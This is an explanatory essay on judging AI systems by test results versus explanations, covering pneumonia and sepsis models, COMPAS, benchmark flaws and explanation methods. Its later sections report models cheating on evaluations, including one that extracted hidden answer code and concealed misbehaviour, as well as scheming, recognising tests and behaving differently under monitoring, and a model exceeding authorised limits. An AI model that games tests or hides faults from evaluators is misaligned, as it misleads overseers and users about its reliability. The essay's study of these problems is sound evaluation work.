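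The manager could solve the problem by running the system on every possible input, but only when there are few of them. A form with 20 yes-or-no boxes has 1,048,576 combinations, which a computer could work through. Nobody could try every possible email. Running the system lets her answer any question about its behaviour that she thinks of asking, but she also needs to know which questions matter and why the answers should hold for emails she didn't try. Shen admits that reaching trust this way can take enormous effort. For inaccessible contracts, "sufficient" seems too strong unless it means only that the manager could in principle obtain any piece of behavioural evidence.

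He also limits his claim about necessity, allowing that someone may be able to judge a system just by understanding it when the system and the contract are both simple. Programmers can check a ten-line program by reading it, but they test a long one. The computer scientist Donald Knuth once warned that some of his code might contain bugs because he had proved it correct but hadn't tried it. Medicine and science in general also put more weight on trials than on theoretical arguments that something should work.

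Shen grants that interpretability can reveal a weakness with little or no test data. In his example, researchers find that an image classifier identifies chocolate sauce by looking for spoons, so they can conclude that it will probably miss chocolate sauce in pictures without spoons. If the manager learned that her system approved any email quoting a genuine invoice number, she would likewise know that a scammer with a stolen invoice could fool it. Shen also grants that understanding a system can help people who don't yet have a precise contract, since they may recognise that the system's reasoning is unfair before they can define the kind of fairness it violates.

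These are mostly ways to find out that a system doesn't deserve trust. Shen thinks that even dozens of findings that a model has learned sensible things would not show that it will perform well, and that tests would still be needed. That seems right for the ordinary invoices. But her tests also leave a gap for scams nobody has seen, and knowing that the system always compares new bank details with a confirmed record would help fill it.

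### Medicines nobody can explain

Doctors have long relied on treatments they couldn't explain. They prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century, although why it works is still uncertain. The philosopher Alex John London used these examples in 2019 to argue that medical AI doesn't have to be explainable either, provided careful trials have shown that it works.

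Plausible explanations have sometimes made medicine worse. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic breast cancer operations because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that this theory was false. London concludes that where people understand causes poorly, they should trust well-tested results over the theories meant to explain them. He would also restrict each AI system to the tasks on which it has passed its tests, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. He calls a general preference for simpler but less accurate systems a "lethal prejudice" because the extra mistakes would kill some patients.

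In 2018, Juan Manuel Durán and Nico Formanek proposed a related view about computer simulations, which they called computational reliabilism. On this view, someone can be justified in believing the results of a simulation she doesn't understand if a reliable process produced them. Durán and Karin Jongsma later applied the idea to medical AI. They judge reliability by four things: verification and validation, tests of robustness, a history of successful and unsuccessful use, and expert knowledge (Grote 2023, *The Allure of Simplicity*). A weather forecaster could use all four. She can check that her program solves its equations correctly and compare its forecasts with the weather. She can also test whether slightly different starting conditions give wildly different results, look up how similar programs have done, and ask meteorologists whether the program's assumptions are reasonable.

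This allows for more kinds of evidence than a single test score, but Grote finds the conditions too vague to apply. Nobody has specified how robust a medical system must be, or how long a history it needs. He also objects to defining a reliable system as one more likely to be right than an unreliable one. If the previous system was right 55 per cent of the time, a new one that is right 56 per cent of the time could count as reliable, but no patient should be satisfied with that.

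Grote also doubts the comparison with drugs. If a trial includes all the relevant kinds of patient, a drug will often have similar effects elsewhere, because it is the same chemical in every hospital and human bodies are broadly alike. But an AI system's accuracy can fall when another hospital in the same city starts using it. One successful trial is therefore better support for wider use of a drug than of an AI system, though this doesn't make explanation necessary.

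Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2022), accept that the examples of aspirin and lithium count against a complete ban on opaque systems. But they argue that doctors might have good reason to prefer systems they can understand, even if those systems are less accurate. An accurate diagnosis helps a patient only if somebody acts on it properly, and doctors may ignore a system they don't understand or misread its output.

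Some made-up numbers show how this could happen. Suppose a doctor working alone is right about 80 per cent of patients. An opaque system is right about 95 per cent, but doctors follow it only 60 per cent of the time and otherwise trust themselves. An interpretable system is right about 92 per cent, and doctors follow it 90 per cent of the time. If their decision to follow has nothing to do with whether the system is right, patients get a correct diagnosis in

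0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.80 = 0.89

of cases with the opaque system, and in

0.9 × 0.92 + 0.1 × 0.80 ≈ 0.91

with the interpretable one. The less accurate system does more good.

Whether doctors behave like this is an empirical question. Hatherley and colleagues cite research in which people were more inclined to reject an algorithm when it seemed opaque. They also cite a study of citizens' juries whose members were less likely to prioritize interpretability over accuracy in healthcare than in other fields, so patients may not share the doctors' preference.

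The reply is a good objection to judging a system by its accuracy in isolation, but it doesn't seriously weaken the case for testing. If interpretable systems lead to better care, a trial that tests the doctor and the system together and follows what happens to patients should show it. London himself wanted trials to measure outcomes that matter to patients. If patients did better with the opaque system, the argument from doctors' behaviour would support using it.

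Even that result would leave one objection unanswered. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) also accepts the comparison with drugs, but points out that medicine involves relationships between people as well as curing disease. A patient may want to know why her doctor recommends removing her breast rather than just the tumour. If the doctor can only tell her that the program is usually right, she has reason to expect a good outcome but still doesn't know why the doctor recommends the larger operation.

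### The robot surgeon

In 2020 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton asked people to imagine having cancer and having to choose between a black-box AI surgeon that couldn't explain how it worked but cured 90 per cent of its patients and a human surgeon who cured 80 per cent. He asked whether they would want the AI surgeon to be illegal.

If the success rates apply equally to every patient, the choice looks easy, because about ten of every 100 patients who chose the human for the sake of an explanation would give up a cure. But Mayo asks where those rates come from, since the human may get the hardest cases. The invented figures below show how much this could matter.

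| | Cured when the tumour is simple | Cured when it is difficult | Share of patients with difficult tumours | Cured overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI surgeon | 95% | 45% | 10% | 90% |
| Human surgeon | 96% | 64% | 50% | 80% |

Here the human is better at both kinds of operation but has a lower overall success rate. A patient who chose by the overall figures would be making a mistake, particularly if her tumour was difficult. Better testing would correct this without anyone having to explain how the AI surgeon works. Assigning patients to the two surgeons at random would show that the human is better, and so would publishing separate results for simple and difficult tumours.

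But patients can't always check whether a test was a good one. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, describe a system for in vitro fertilisation whose reported score was too high because the test included many obvious cases. They argue that when people can't trust the reported figures, being able to follow a system's reasoning becomes crucial for deciding whether to trust it. An independent test would also help, if someone can run one.

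Cynthia Rudin, who led that paper, also argued in a 2019 article with Joanna Radin that the surgeon example offers a false choice, because it assumes that the accurate surgeon has to be a black box. If someone built an AI surgeon that was both accurate and interpretable, there would be no need to choose between accuracy and interpretability. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Rudin calls it a myth that interpretability necessarily means giving up accuracy.

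American courts use a secret formula called COMPAS, which can require more than 130 pieces of information, to predict whether defendants will offend again. Rudin and colleagues report that it seems no more accurate than a very simple decision tree that uses a couple of facts. They also argue that a model people can follow is easier to correct, so interpretability often makes the final system more accurate. They cite interpretable neural networks that match opaque ones on difficult image-recognition tasks.

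Shen agrees that transparent models aren't always weaker, but notes that they haven't matched the best black boxes in many important applications. Grote thinks very simple models may not be feasible in medicine, and has more hope for neural networks with some interpretable parts. These disagreements are about particular tasks, so transparent models' success with COMPAS is only weak evidence of how well they would work in surgery.

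Rudin and Radin's reply is more useful to people who build AI surgeons than to a patient who needs an operation next week. Rudin has proposed that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should use a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. Someone who cares only about test results could accept that, since they would lose no accuracy by it. But if the best interpretable surgeon available cures 85 per cent of patients, the patient still faces Hinton's choice, with a smaller gap between the cure rates.

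### Two signs of cancer

The less intuitive option can be only slightly better. Suppose a program looks for cancer in microscope images of cells and can use either of two protein clusters. Cluster A looks normal, even to an expert, while cluster B is large, dark and ugly. Ratings based on A put a randomly chosen cancerous cell above a randomly chosen healthy one 99.0% of the time, compared with 98.9% for B. The two clusters nearly always appear together in cancerous cells. Oncologists find B far more convincing and ask the developers to give it more weight.

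If the difference is real, the developers would accept a few more mistakes because one cluster looks nastier, and patients have no reason to want that. Anyone who thinks the developers should refuse to do this has to explain why they should ever accept a much larger loss of accuracy to make a system's decisions seem more reasonable.

But the program in this example isn't opaque. Everyone knows that it uses A, and that A goes with cancer slightly more often than B does. The oncologists have an explanation but dislike it. So the example shows that a system shouldn't have to match people's intuitions, but not how much accuracy is worth giving up to learn what it is doing.

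The weight the oncologists' preference deserves also depends on why they find B more convincing. If they merely think that B looks dangerous, it deserves little. But if they know how tumours produce B, while A's link with cancer might come from the way one laboratory prepares its slides, they have a better reason to expect B to work elsewhere. That could easily outweigh a difference of one pair in a thousand. The original test couldn't have provided this reason if all its slides came from the same laboratory. Testing on slides from other laboratories could settle the question, if the developers can get them.

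### Whether people are opaque too

AI systems may be opaque, but so are the people they might replace. Neither a surgeon nor her patient can trace what happens in her brain when she decides where to cut. In the University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives*, Hinton points out that both people and neural networks can read a written number without being able to explain how. John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that demanding more transparency from algorithms than from people may be a double standard. They also observed, in a passage quoted by Hatherley and colleagues, that people are often wrong about their own motives and make up explanations afterwards.

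A bank might tell an applicant that it rejected him for having too little collateral when the real reason was his religion. Peter Norvig uses this example in his *AI Podcast* interview to show that an explanation isn't guaranteed to be true, whether it comes from a person or a computer. The applicant can't tell the real reason from his own case, but someone who looked at all the bank's decisions might find that it kept rejecting people of his religion who had plenty of collateral. This is a reason to favour testing over explanations for both people and machines.

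Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defend a double standard for AI systems and people. As Grote summarises their reply, technical systems malfunction because people designed them badly, so somebody must be able to examine the technical details to fix the fault. Nobody designed the surgeon's brain, and hospitals deal with her mistakes by retraining or supervising her. This is a good reason for engineers to have access to a system's workings. But airline passengers rely on planes without inspecting the engines, so the argument gives less support to the idea that every patient or finance manager needs to understand how an AI system works.

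Uwe Peters argues in reply that people who explain a decision often regulate themselves afterwards so that their behaviour fits the explanation. If the manager's colleague tells her that he held back a payment because he always rings suppliers about new bank details, she can hold him to that. He may not always have done so before, but he now has a reason to. A program that analyses an AI system's decision and reports which factors influenced it doesn't commit the system to anything. People may still treat the report like a colleague's explanation and expect the system to behave accordingly.

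Peters's point weakens the claim that people are just as opaque as machines, because a person's stated reasons can become accurate even if they weren't at first. But this depends on the person wanting to be consistent, and a con artist won't feel bound by the explanations he gives.

The manager can also simulate her colleague's decisions, however imperfectly, because his brain is enough like her own. She can't do this with the payment system, though she can't see inside either one. The argument from human opacity shows that she doesn't need to understand a mechanism to rely on it, but it doesn't follow that she can learn as much about a machine from a test score as she could about a person from the same record.

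### What people do with an accuracy figure

The case for relying on test results also depends on people being able to use them sensibly. Ming Yin, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Hanna Wallach studied this in experiments published in 2019. Members of the public predicted whether people at speed-dating events would want to see each other again, saw a model's prediction, and could then change their own. The researchers varied both the model's stated accuracy on held-out data and the accuracy participants saw for themselves. They measured trust by counting how often participants switched to the model's prediction and by asking them how much they trusted it.

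Both figures affected trust, and what people had seen could change how much the stated accuracy influenced them. Adjusting to experience is reasonable, since a model may do worse in use than it did in the test. But a few cases are weak evidence against a large test, if the test was a fair sample. If the manager's system is 98 per cent accurate, it has an 18 per cent chance of making at least one mistake in its first ten payments. Exactly one mistake in ten would be only about 2.3 times as likely if its true accuracy were 90 per cent. If she began by thinking the vendor's figure ten times as likely as 90 per cent, that one mistake should make her somewhat more suspicious of it, but she should still think it about four times as likely.

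## When good test results do not carry over to use

A large, fair test tells the manager how often the AI system will fail on payments like the ones in the test. Some of her payments will be different. Let u be the share of her payments that are unlike the test cases, p_tested the system's failure rate on payments like the test cases, and p_untested its failure rate on the others. Its failure rate in her office is then

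(1 − u) · p_tested + u · p_untested.

Suppose the vendor improves the system until it fails on only 0.1 per cent of test invoices. If 2 per cent of her payments are unlike those invoices and the system gets 30 per cent of them wrong, its overall failure rate is

0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.30 ≈ 0.007,

or 0.7 per cent, which is seven times the measured rate.

Further work on the familiar invoices would hardly help. Even if the system never failed on one again, the overall failure rate would only fall to 0.6 per cent. A longer test of the same kind wouldn't help either, because a run of tests without a failure puts an upper bound on p_tested but not on u or p_untested.

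When a wrong payment costs $990, the manager can accept a failure rate of up to 1 per cent, so she could still rely on this system. But she shouldn't if more than about 3 per cent of her payments were unlike the test invoices. She could estimate u by comparing last year's payments with the vendor's test set. p_untested is harder to estimate, since it is the failure rate on payments nobody has tested.

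The formula also uses p_tested without correction, and that figure can mislead her if the test measures the wrong thing or the system behaves differently when it detects a test.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

In the mid-1990s, researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions. On one set of records, a neural network gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor 86 per cent of the time, which is called an AUC ("area under the curve") of 0.86. Logistic regression, a simpler statistical method, scored 0.77, and guessing would score 0.5. But the team decided that neural networks were too risky to use on patients and chose logistic regression.

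*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why. Another program trained on the same kind of records produced rules that people could read, one of which was that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. The team asked doctors about this rule, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a talk about the project. The doctors thought the pattern was probably real. Asthmatics with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died.

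A test wouldn't reveal the danger. Suppose 5 per cent of asthmatics die if they go straight to intensive care, but 20 per cent would die at home. A model that gives asthmatics a 5 per cent risk will be right about those in the test set, because they went straight to intensive care. If a hospital then uses the model to decide whom to send home, it will send the asthmatics home, and they will die at four times the predicted rate. The test set may contain hundreds of asthmatics, but asthmatics who are sent home still belong to the untested share of cases, because every asthmatic in the test set received intensive care.

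The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the asthma pattern as well. They could have fixed that, for example by removing asthma from the data, but they worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. If pregnant women also received more intensive treatment, a neural network might recommend sending them home.

London's advice to rely on careful trials doesn't fully deal with this case. The project was meant to lead to a clinical trial, which might well have exposed the asthma rule, but only by putting asthmatics at risk. Caruana and his colleagues later analysed one of the original datasets, with 14,199 patients, using a model that shows the effect of each factor on a separate graph. The asthma pattern appeared again, and the model also predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that these patients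 had also received earlier or more intensive care.

Language models can also pass a test for reasons that won't help them in use. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in 2024, contains 500 programming problems from public software projects. A model receives a description of a fault and has to change the code so that it passes hidden tests. Because the projects are public, the original programmers' fixes can end up in a model's training data.

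OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that all the leading models it examined could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem description, for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash could do this for one task when given little more than its ID number. OpenAI's own GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One required an option that the description never mentioned, and the model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the option from the project's release notes.

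The test problems weren't really held out from training, so the scores partly measured memory. Having seen the answers to those problems doesn't help a model repair a firm's own unpublished software.

### Moving to another hospital

About one in three patients who die in an American hospital has sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical-records software, released a model that predicts which patients will develop it. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reported an AUC of only 0.63 across 38,455 hospitalisations in Michigan. The model missed 67 per cent of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18 per cent of all patients in the study.

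Part of the gap arose because Epic and the Michigan researchers defined sepsis differently, so it was not simply a case of distribution shift, in which a model is used on different patients from those in its original test. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified cases from billing codes and counted sepsis as starting when a doctor or nurse intervened. The researchers used a definition closer to the official ones and left out predictions made after staff had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition wasn't the one that mattered to patients.

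Timing matters because a model can seem to predict sepsis by picking up signs that doctors already suspect it, such as an order for antibiotics. HealthITAnalytics describes an evaluation in which Epic's model had an AUC of 0.62 when researchers included some predictions made after doctors had recognised the sepsis. Without those predictions, the AUC was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.

However, the model's accuracy varied a great deal between hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined results from studies with 922,754 cases in total and found an average AUC of 0.65. Chance could explain almost none of the variation between the results.

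In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which each hospital can adjust using its own past records. Epic reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tracked the model's performance in 227,091 hospital visits across four health systems. It also reported, for each health system, the highest alert threshold, on the model's scale of 0 to 100, that would still catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases.

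| Health system | AUC | Alert threshold | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

This time the developer's figures held up reasonably well. The new version was better than the old one at all four health systems, so good test results sometimes do carry over. But all four had adjusted the model to their own patients, so the study doesn't show how well it would work without that adjustment. A threshold that suits one hospital may also be wrong for another. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60 per cent of its cases, so it would have caught fewer with Emory's threshold of 37.

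The table also leaves out some patients. The model's scores are unreliable during the first hour if there is no blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. At Michigan, this removed 30 per cent of the sepsis cases. If those patients got no useful warning and the model caught 60 per cent of the rest, it caught about 42 per cent of all cases. A Michigan doctor who saw only the AUC wouldn't know that these patients had been excluded.

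### Scoring the wrong thing

Even when a test uses the right cases, its marking can still be wrong. OpenAI examined 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that one of its models, o3, couldn't solve consistently, and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 per cent of the problems. One problem was to make a program recognise a certain kind of notation, but the hidden tests required the solution to contain a function called "get_annotation", so a correct solution that used another name would fail.

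That makes about 82 of the set's 500 problems faulty. If a system could pass them only through luck or inside knowledge, the highest score it could earn on merit would be about 84 per cent. The best published score was already 80.9 per cent, which left little room to measure further progress.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another test, SWE-bench Pro. Within eight months, the best models' scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent. But OpenAI withdrew its recommendation after a second audit, reported in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30 per cent of these tasks were also broken. AI agents supervised by humans had found faults in 200 tasks, and human engineers had found faults in 249.

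Some of the faulty tests rejected correct solutions, which made models look worse than they were, while others accepted incomplete solutions and made models look better. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3 per cent must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, and nobody can tell from the score how many of those solutions would work. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

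Copying also caused trouble for METR, which measures how long a task AI models can complete. Its "50% time horizon" is the time a person needs for tasks that a model completes half of the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR calculates this from more than 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that it had detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimate of what the model could do depended on how METR treated its attempts to cheat.

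| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied partly on other test scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of its competitors. (OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication. METR says that it didn't change its conclusions as a result.)

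Running more tasks would narrow the confidence intervals but wouldn't settle which row to use. An employer who wants working software should count cheating as failure, because a copied answer won't be available for a new task. Someone who wants to know the limits of the model's abilities has a harder problem, because cheating doesn't show whether the model could have done the task honestly. In Shen's terms, these two people have different contracts with the system, and the same attempts can satisfy one contract and break the other.

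### Systems that recognise tests

Suppose a restaurant cleans its kitchen whenever it expects an inspector. The council would learn no more from ten announced inspections than from one about how clean the kitchen is on an ordinary day. Each inspector correctly finds the kitchen clean, but the inspections sample only days when the restaurant expects them, and customers eat there on other days.

Testing an AI system depends on the system treating a case the same way in a test as in use. If the system recognises tests and acts differently in them, this condition fails, even if the test cases are otherwise identical to real ones. All real cases are then untested, so u, the untested share in the formula, is effectively 1.

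Running more tests reduces random error, but it does not correct the error that arises when a model behaves better in cases it takes for tests. Suppose a model recognises 90 per cent of tests and mistakes 20 per cent of real cases for tests. If it never misbehaves when it thinks it is being tested, and misbehaves 10 per cent of the time otherwise, it will misbehave in 1 per cent of tests and 8 per cent of real cases. Researchers could measure the rate in tests to within about 0.6 percentage points with 1,000 tests, and to within about 0.06 with 100,000, but the rate in real cases would still be 7 points higher.

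In general, let h be the share of tests that the model recognises and f the share of real cases that it mistakes for tests. Let a be its failure rate when it thinks it is in a test and b its failure rate when it doesn't. The failure rate in use then exceeds the rate in tests by

(h − f)(b − a).

The gap disappears if the model can't tell tests from real cases (h = f) or behaves the same way regardless (a = b). The gap can also be negative, because a model might behave worse in a test if it concludes that nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

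Many models can tell tests from real use fairly well. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models records of 413 tests and 333 real interactions and asked whether each was a test. The AUC ranged from 0.76 for the weakest models to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, which means that Opus 4.6 would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real interaction 89 per cent of the time. They also compared successive models from three companies, and each company's newest model did best.

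Li and colleagues treat these results as an upper limit on how well a model would spot tests unprompted, because a model that can spot them when asked may not do so otherwise. They also took their real interactions from public sources, which may not resemble the private conversations that companies handle. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) points out that detecting a test and acting on it can vary partly independently. The experiment provides evidence about h and f in the formula but none about a and b.

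Other evidence comes from what models write while they work. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in an evaluation in up to a third of the runs in which it schemed. Li and colleagues write that, according to Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate at which the model mentioned being tested rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training.

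More recent models don't show a steady trend. Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned tests less than its predecessor did. But Anthropic's report, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, says that further analysis suggested that the model could often recognise tests without saying so. Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, mentioned them more than other recent Claude models on Anthropic's main measure, although a second measure pointed the other way. Counting such remarks is therefore a poor way to find out how many tests a model recognises. (Researchers have also found signs of the distinction inside models, as *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports of six of them.)

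GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour quite openly, and METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported this. METR might become more concerned if a future model showed far fewer such faults, because the model could have learned to hide them. A clean record alone does little to distinguish a well-behaved model from one that is good at concealment, since researchers would expect it from both.

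### What better testing can fix

People who favour testing can answer that these are reasons to test better, for example by making tests more realistic. The manager could give the system last year's payment requests from her own office, with a few scams hidden among them. A smaller share of her payments would then be unlike the tests, and the tests would be harder to recognise.

A test can be useful even if the model recognises it as a test. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, distinguish suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the test's artificial surroundings. If an odd request makes a model suspect a test, the same request will probably do so in real use. The model then behaves similarly in both, and the test remains a reasonable guide. If the model is suspicious because the company in the test has no other emails, its behaviour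 may change when it is used in a real company.

A test built from real conversations may still not look real to a model. Some developers build such tests by removing the last reply and having a new model write another. Li and colleagues found that these conversations keep traces of the model that wrote the original replies. For example, models judged conversations with Claude to be more like real use than those with OpenAI's or Google's models, and replacing up to nine messages didn't remove the difference.

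Another remedy is to keep checking a system once people are using it. The cases then come from real use, so they include unfamiliar ones in the right proportion. But finding a problem can take a long time. Suppose the manager's system makes 1,000 payments a month and gets 0.7 per cent of them wrong, and she checks one payment in 20 at random. She would need to check 143 payments on average to find an error, which would take nearly three months. By then the system would have made about 20 wrong payments.

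A person checking an AI system's results also has to recognise its errors. Researchers studying a sepsis model counted only patients who eventually received cultures and antibiotics, so if doctors and the model both missed a case, it didn't count against the model. An AI system might also behave differently when it detects monitoring. METR thinks that outsiders can't rule this out by testing a model before release, and that they would need much deeper access to the company's internal systems.

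Developers can also release a system in stages. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the company first gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners, at the request of the US government. The manager could start by letting her system make only payments under $500 to established suppliers, which would limit her losses while she learned more about it. But those payments wouldn't show her much about how it would handle large payments to new suppliers, just as trusted partners may not use a model as criminals would.

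Tests can give a company reason to hold a system back. For example, a developer might shelve the release of a new model after finding in its own tests that the model doesn't reliably stay within its authorised limits.

Evaluation awareness is a weaker reason to dismiss a bad result like this than a good one. A model that hides its faults during tests will look safer than it is, but a model that exceeds its authority in a test is clearly capable of doing so. If it did so only because it thought the situation wasn't real, the developer may have delayed a safe product, which is probably a smaller mistake than releasing a dangerous one. But developers can't learn from shelved models how often tests miss such problems, because they would have released any model whose faults went undetected.

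None of these remedies corrects a bad scoring rule. OpenAI found the faults in SWE-bench by having people and AI agents examine the tasks, solutions and tests one by one. The manager could do something similar on a small scale by asking the vendor for 50 of its test invoices and marking the answers herself.

The asthma rule is harder to catch by testing. The pneumonia records came from real patients, so a more realistic test wouldn't have helped. Monitoring might have revealed the rule, but only after hospitals had begun sending asthmatics home. The researchers found it before that happened because one of their models was simple enough to read.

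## Whether a system's explanations help people judge it

The pneumonia researchers caught the asthma rule because they could read it. The finance manager can't read the payment system's rules, but she might still get an explanation of what it does. The vendor could sell her a model simple enough to follow, such as a short list of conditions for approving a payment, or add a second program that works out which details of a request most affected each decision. If the system is a language model, she could also ask it to explain its decisions.

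The kind of explanation the manager should want depends on what she needs it for. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, found that researchers had several motives for making models interpretable, and that some of these conflicted. Many researchers wanted people to be able to trust a model, but "trust" could mean several things. If it means confidence that the model is accurate, a good test can provide that without an explanation. It can also mean feeling at ease with the model, or being willing to hand over control to it. Someone deciding whether to hand over control may care which cases the model gets wrong as well as how many. For example, the manager might accept a system that failed only on invoices that would also have fooled her colleague.

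An explanation could reassure her without helping her tell which payments will go wrong. That is a reason to check whether each kind of explanation helps people predict what the system will do and notice its mistakes.

### Models simple enough to follow

Simulatability is how well a person can predict a system's output on a new input, given an explanation or some experience of the system. Researchers test it by showing people an explanation and asking them to make such predictions. They also need a comparison group that doesn't see the explanation, because some outputs are easy to guess without it.

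In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 members of the public, who estimated apartment prices with a model's help. The model was a formula that added up an amount for each feature of an apartment. Some participants used a version with two features, floor area and number of bathrooms, and others used one with eight. Half of each group could see the formula. Everyone saw the same apartments and almost always the same predicted prices, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

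People who saw the two-feature formula were best at predicting the model's price estimates. But they followed those estimates no more closely than people who used the eight-feature version as a black box, although most would have done better on ordinary apartments by copying the model. Hatherley and colleagues, in defending interpretable medical systems, assume that doctors will act on them more readily. The apartment experiments found no such effect, though pricing apartments is very different from practising medicine.

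The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced this apartment far too high. Participants who could see the formula could see the reason for the error, but in the first two experiments they corrected the price less than those who couldn't see it. The researchers suspected that the extra detail distracted people from the odd layout. In the last experiment they added a note pointing out the unusual layout, and the difference between the groups essentially disappeared.

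The apartment-pricing result is consistent with the pneumonia case. The doctors who questioned the asthma rule were examining the model itself, while the people pricing apartments had a dozen estimates to make and a formula beside each one. A readable model seems most useful to someone who looks for faults in it before anybody relies on it. If the manager bought a system with readable rules, she should probably read them carefully once, then have the software flag unusual requests for her.

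### Explanations computed afterwards

Many models are too complicated to read, so researchers have developed methods for explaining their decisions one at a time. A popular one is LIME, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016. *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems* (2019) notes that people often call such methods "black box" because they ignore the model's inner workings.

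Suppose the payment system approves an invoice for $1,000. LIME makes many copies of the invoice, altering details such as the supplier or the amount, and records what the system does with each. It then fits a simple formula to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The manager might learn that the supplier's name counted heavily towards approval and the amount hardly at all. Even if that is true of invoices for about $1,000, it could be false of one for $40,000, because the formula only describes the system's behaviour near the case it explains.

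*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested five explanation methods by having people predict a model's outputs. LIME clearly helped with data in tables, and a method that compares a case with typical examples helped people predict what the model would do with altered inputs. The other tests showed no clear improvement. People's ratings of an explanation's quality also didn't seem to predict whether it would help them, so a manager couldn't choose between methods by asking which one her staff liked.

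Some methods for explaining image classifiers produce explanations that don't depend much on the classifier. A saliency map highlights the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered most to the classifier. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that if a map explains what a network has learned, it should change when the network has learned something else or nothing at all. In one check, they replaced the network's learned numbers with random ones and redrew the maps. In the other, they trained a network on randomly labelled pictures.

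*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two of the methods fully passed. Given a handwritten zero, many methods produced a sensible-looking map even for a network that had been trained on random labels and did no better than guessing. Adebayo and colleagues compared such maps to edge detection, which traces the outlines in a picture without any trained model. A person looking at the map sees the outline of a zero and assumes that the network detected it too.

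*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) describes later work in which researchers argued that the checks' results depend on the pictures used. When they tested with pictures containing several objects or parts of objects, guided backpropagation, a method that had failed the original checks, passed. Failing one version of the checks may therefore not be enough reason to discard a method. But passing shows only that the method's map depends on the model, and such a map could still mislead people about what the model will do next.

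### More trust or better trust

*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between how explainable a system was and how much its users trusted it. This doesn't show that the users' trust was better calibrated. If explanations lead a manager to accept 90 per cent of a system's recommendations instead of 80, and she accepts good and bad ones equally often, she trusts the system more but is no better at catching its mistakes.

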